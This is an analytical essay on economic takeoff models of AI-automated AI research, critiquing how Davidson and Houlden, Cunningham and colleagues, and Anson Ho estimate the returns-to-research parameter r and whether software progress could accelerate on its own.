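Davidson and Houlden estimate that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has automated AI research, measured as gains in capability at fixed training compute. They point out that the possible reduction in compute at fixed capability could be much smaller, because nobody could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.

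Their simulation doesn't keep these units entirely consistent. It counts an improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful as doubling the number of AI workers, and they estimate that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two of these. Their median distance of 11 orders of magnitude is about 37 doublings of training efficiency, or about 73 doublings in the simulation's units. But the simulation converts the distance at four doublings a year for 11 years, which gives only 44. With 73, r would fall more slowly and progress could accelerate for longer.

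### The rates that modellers use

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) was one of the first formal takeoff models. It covers hardware research, growing investment and partial automation as well as software. A software rate measured while budgets were growing is less of a problem in a model that lets compute grow, but it becomes misleading if the modeller then holds compute fixed. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes Davidson's concern that software might be improving fastest at whatever researchers can easily measure.

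Many later models take r from Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image recognition corresponds to the nine-month doubling time that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated statistically. If the steady-trend formula holds, those two figures imply that research input doubled about every 12.6 months. Ho says the existing estimates of r for language models use the threefold yearly rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

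Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, combines evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science. It uses the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort and concludes that software probably improves faster than effort grows, which puts r above 1. Ho says that Eth and Davidson thought the threefold rate was too low.

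Davidson and Houlden build on that work. They start from Epoch AI's 1.4 and adjust it in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| A more capable model is worth more than extra copies of the old one | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves models too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Hardware stops growing in scale | 1.7 |
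| Improvements become harder to find before full automation | 1.2 |

The hardware step depends on how one measures software progress. Davidson and Houlden reason that bigger computers let researchers discover methods that would not have worked on smaller ones, which can't happen if hardware is fixed. To correct for this, they replace Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month doubling time with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found at AlexNet's level of accuracy, and multiply r by 9/16. Without that step, their final estimate of r would be about 2.1 instead of 1.2. Applying the correction directly to their starting estimate of 1.4 would give an r of 0.8, and progress would fade.

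The difference between the two doubling times may be partly noise, since the interval around the nine-month estimate includes 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also did not hold hardware fixed, because the compute needed to match AlexNet kept falling during their study. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and think a fixed scale might show slightly faster progress.

The step for experiments is also questionable. If labour and experimental compute had grown equally fast and each counted for half of research input, as in their median assumptions, freezing compute would halve r from 4 to 2. They lower it only to 3 because the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and labs haven't been able to run more experiments of that relative size as their compute has grown.

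To estimate the current rate of progress, Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's doubling time of eight or nine months for pre-training. They shorten it to six months to include post-training, then to three because more capable models are worth more than extra copies. Doubling every three months is a 16-fold gain per year, the same as Scher's median. The match is a coincidence, since Scher measured the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score.

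Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. They use an r of 1.2 and an eightfold initial speed-up, with wide ranges around both.

The research supplement to *AI 2027* (2025), a takeoff scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, relies less on r. Davidson and Houlden explain that the supplement starts from estimates of how long human researchers would take to build superhuman AI without AI assistance, then estimates how much AI would speed them up. This avoids measuring A over the past decade but requires a judgement about how much research remains.

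Cunningham and colleagues define A by the training compute needed for a fixed capability. They use the threefold yearly rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and assume that research input also triples each year, which makes r equal to 1. They also mention another measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, which fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Using that rate would lower r to 0.85, and perhaps further if some of the fall came from faster chips.

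To estimate r, the modellers mostly take statistical estimates for older systems and correct them by judgement. None of them starts from a measured capability gain at a fixed frontier budget.

### How much the rate matters

The table assumes that research input grows threefold a year. A software rate of 1.9-fold corresponds to Forethought's 13-month doubling time at constant compute, and the other rates are familiar estimates for language models. The last two columns show how much each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate once research input rises with A. The first sets λ to 1, and the second replaces λ with 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's median after allowing for duplicated work and limited compute for experiments.

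| Yearly software growth | r | Change per doubling, λ = 1 | Change per doubling, 0.3 in place of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 0.6 | 0.6× | 0.86× |
| 3× | 1.0 | 1.0× | 1.00× |
| 6× | 1.6 | 1.3× | 1.08× |
| 10× | 2.1 | 1.4× | 1.11× |

These factors compound. After ten doublings, an improvement of about a thousandfold, an r of 2.1 makes growth 37 times as fast if λ is 1 and three times as fast if λ is 0.3. With an r of 0.6, growth slows to less than a hundredth of its starting rate if λ is 1 and to about a quarter if λ is 0.3. This calculation holds r constant, whereas Davidson and Houlden assume that it falls as software approaches its limits.

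The growth of research input matters as much as the growth of software. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The next table uses the low figure for staff and the figure for chips, again with λ at 1:

| Yearly software growth | r, inputs growing 2× | Change per doubling | r, inputs growing 3.3× | Change per doubling |
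|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 0.9 | 0.9× | 0.5 | 0.6× |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.3× | 0.9 | 0.9× |
| 6× | 2.6 | 1.5× | 1.5 | 1.3× |
| 10× | 3.3 | 1.6× | 1.9 | 1.4× |

If software improves 3-fold a year, this range of input growth alone is enough to move r from above 1 to below 1. Both input series are imperfect, because total staff includes people who do no research and the chip count covers far more than research. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending. If salaries are a third of that spending, as one estimate for training costs suggests, and staff grow 2.5-fold a year, the weighted growth is almost exactly 3-fold a year.

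That figure may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If running these models now makes up a substantial part of research spending, research input is growing faster than threefold, so a given rate of software progress implies a lower r.

### A threshold in units of capability

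Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that research input rises in proportion to A. They ask how much research input would have to rise with each added point of capability for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is

r × s × k > 1

Here s is the proportional rise in research input for each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and k is the number of points added when ln A rises by 1. If software and training compute raise capability in the same way, k is the slope of the scaling curve. They estimate it at 6.5, so if r is 1, the threshold for s is about 15% per point.

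For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress probably isn't currently accelerating in a self-sustaining way. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say it is meant as a first draft.

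A faster rate of software progress appears to change the conclusion, but the calculation combines numbers that don't fit together. At 10-fold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But if k is 6.5, software progress at that rate adds 6.5 × ln 10, or 15 points a year. That would be the whole recent rise of the frontier on Epoch AI's index and would leave nothing for the growth of training compute.

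Working with the fixed-budget gain directly avoids this mistake. If software adds Δb points a year at a fixed budget, then g_A = Δb/k. Substituting this into the condition cancels k:

(Δb/g_R) × s > 1

The condition no longer explicitly requires the uncertain slope of the scaling curve. Cunningham and colleagues take theirs from a regression across models of different dates, which probably makes it too steep. (The slope can still enter indirectly, since researchers use it to estimate Δb.)

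If software supplies 54% of a 15-point yearly gain, the share Ho and colleagues found on their own scale, Δb is about 8 points. With research input tripling each year, the threshold is 14%, close to the published 15%. A value of 9% would be enough only if software supplied almost 13 of the 15 points. But if research input only doubled each year, 8 points would be enough, so the conclusion that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% makes it look.

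### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

Anson Ho argues that existing estimates of r need two corrections. One is that software progress is probably faster than the threefold a year that many of them use, which means r is higher. He writes that his best guess of 10-fold a year should raise r "several-fold", but under the steady-trend formula it only about doubles r, from 1.0 to 2.1 if research input grows threefold a year.

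Ho adds that progress may have sped up only recently, with the rise of post-training. If so, dividing a recent rate of software progress by an older rate of input growth would give a wrong estimate of r.

The other correction lowers r. Growth equations treat all measured software progress as a result of research, including the gains that scale-dependent algorithms deliver only because training runs get larger. Those gains would stop if compute stopped growing.

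If half of a 10-fold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from larger training runs, research alone would account for about 3.2-fold. r would then fall back from 2.1 to just under 1.1, almost cancelling the first correction. Forethought's comparison of growing and constant budgets implies a share of roughly half, but it covers pre-training methods. Much of the case for 10-fold a year rests on better data and post-training, and nobody knows the share due to larger runs there.

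Ho writes that, to his knowledge, no existing model explicitly counts larger training runs as a source of software progress. Davidson and Houlden's hardware step comes close. It concerns new methods that researchers can discover only on bigger computers, while Ho's correction concerns old methods that save more compute on bigger computers. Both effects should make r lower when compute is fixed, so applying Ho's second correction in full to Davidson and Houlden's final estimate of 1.2 would count part of the effect twice.

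Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme equation, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A beyond 100 adds nothing until T grows. If capability worked this way, automated researchers could find better algorithms and still gain no capability on existing hardware.

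They also give a reason to expect a less extreme outcome. Labs may have developed methods that work best at large scale because their budgets were growing. Researchers who expected compute to stay fixed would look for different methods, as academic labs with small budgets already do to some extent. The share of past progress that depended on scale would then overstate how much progress slows when compute stops growing.

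Ho is unsure of the net effect of his two corrections, but he thinks a software-driven explosion is less likely than he did before his review. He still thinks there is about a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in a single year.

### Whether software has a single level

These growth equations represent software with one number, A, but successive improvements have often been in different abilities. A tenfold gain in mathematics followed by a tenfold gain in factual recall isn't a hundredfold gain in either. If A over ten years is the product of such gains, it may not measure any ability that a system has, and an r calculated from it would be of little use for estimating how quickly AI systems could improve the abilities they need for research.

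Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Training a system to optimize code is comparatively easy because a computer can check the result. The feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms could therefore raise narrow capabilities quickly, while broad ones improve slowly for lack of suitable data.

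Even within AI research, one slow component can limit overall progress. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute for a training run, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole run only 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it can make the run more than twice as efficient. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. If r is measured while such a component is improving rapidly, it could be well above 1 and then fall quickly.

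The usual reply is that many gains carry over from one ability to another. Ho and colleagues' single capability number explains an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. It also explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. But Claude models do better than predicted at repairing real software and worse on a test that requires understanding images.

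This supports using one number to compare models, but it's weaker evidence that improving one ability improves others. Developers work on many abilities at once, so scores could rise together even if progress on one ability didn't help the rest. As a hypothetical example of one improvement helping many abilities, Cunningham and colleagues describe a system built to optimize benchmarks that discovers how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any task.

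A takeoff model requires only that enough gains make AI systems better at AI research, not that every gain carries over. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say that how greater capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in their model.
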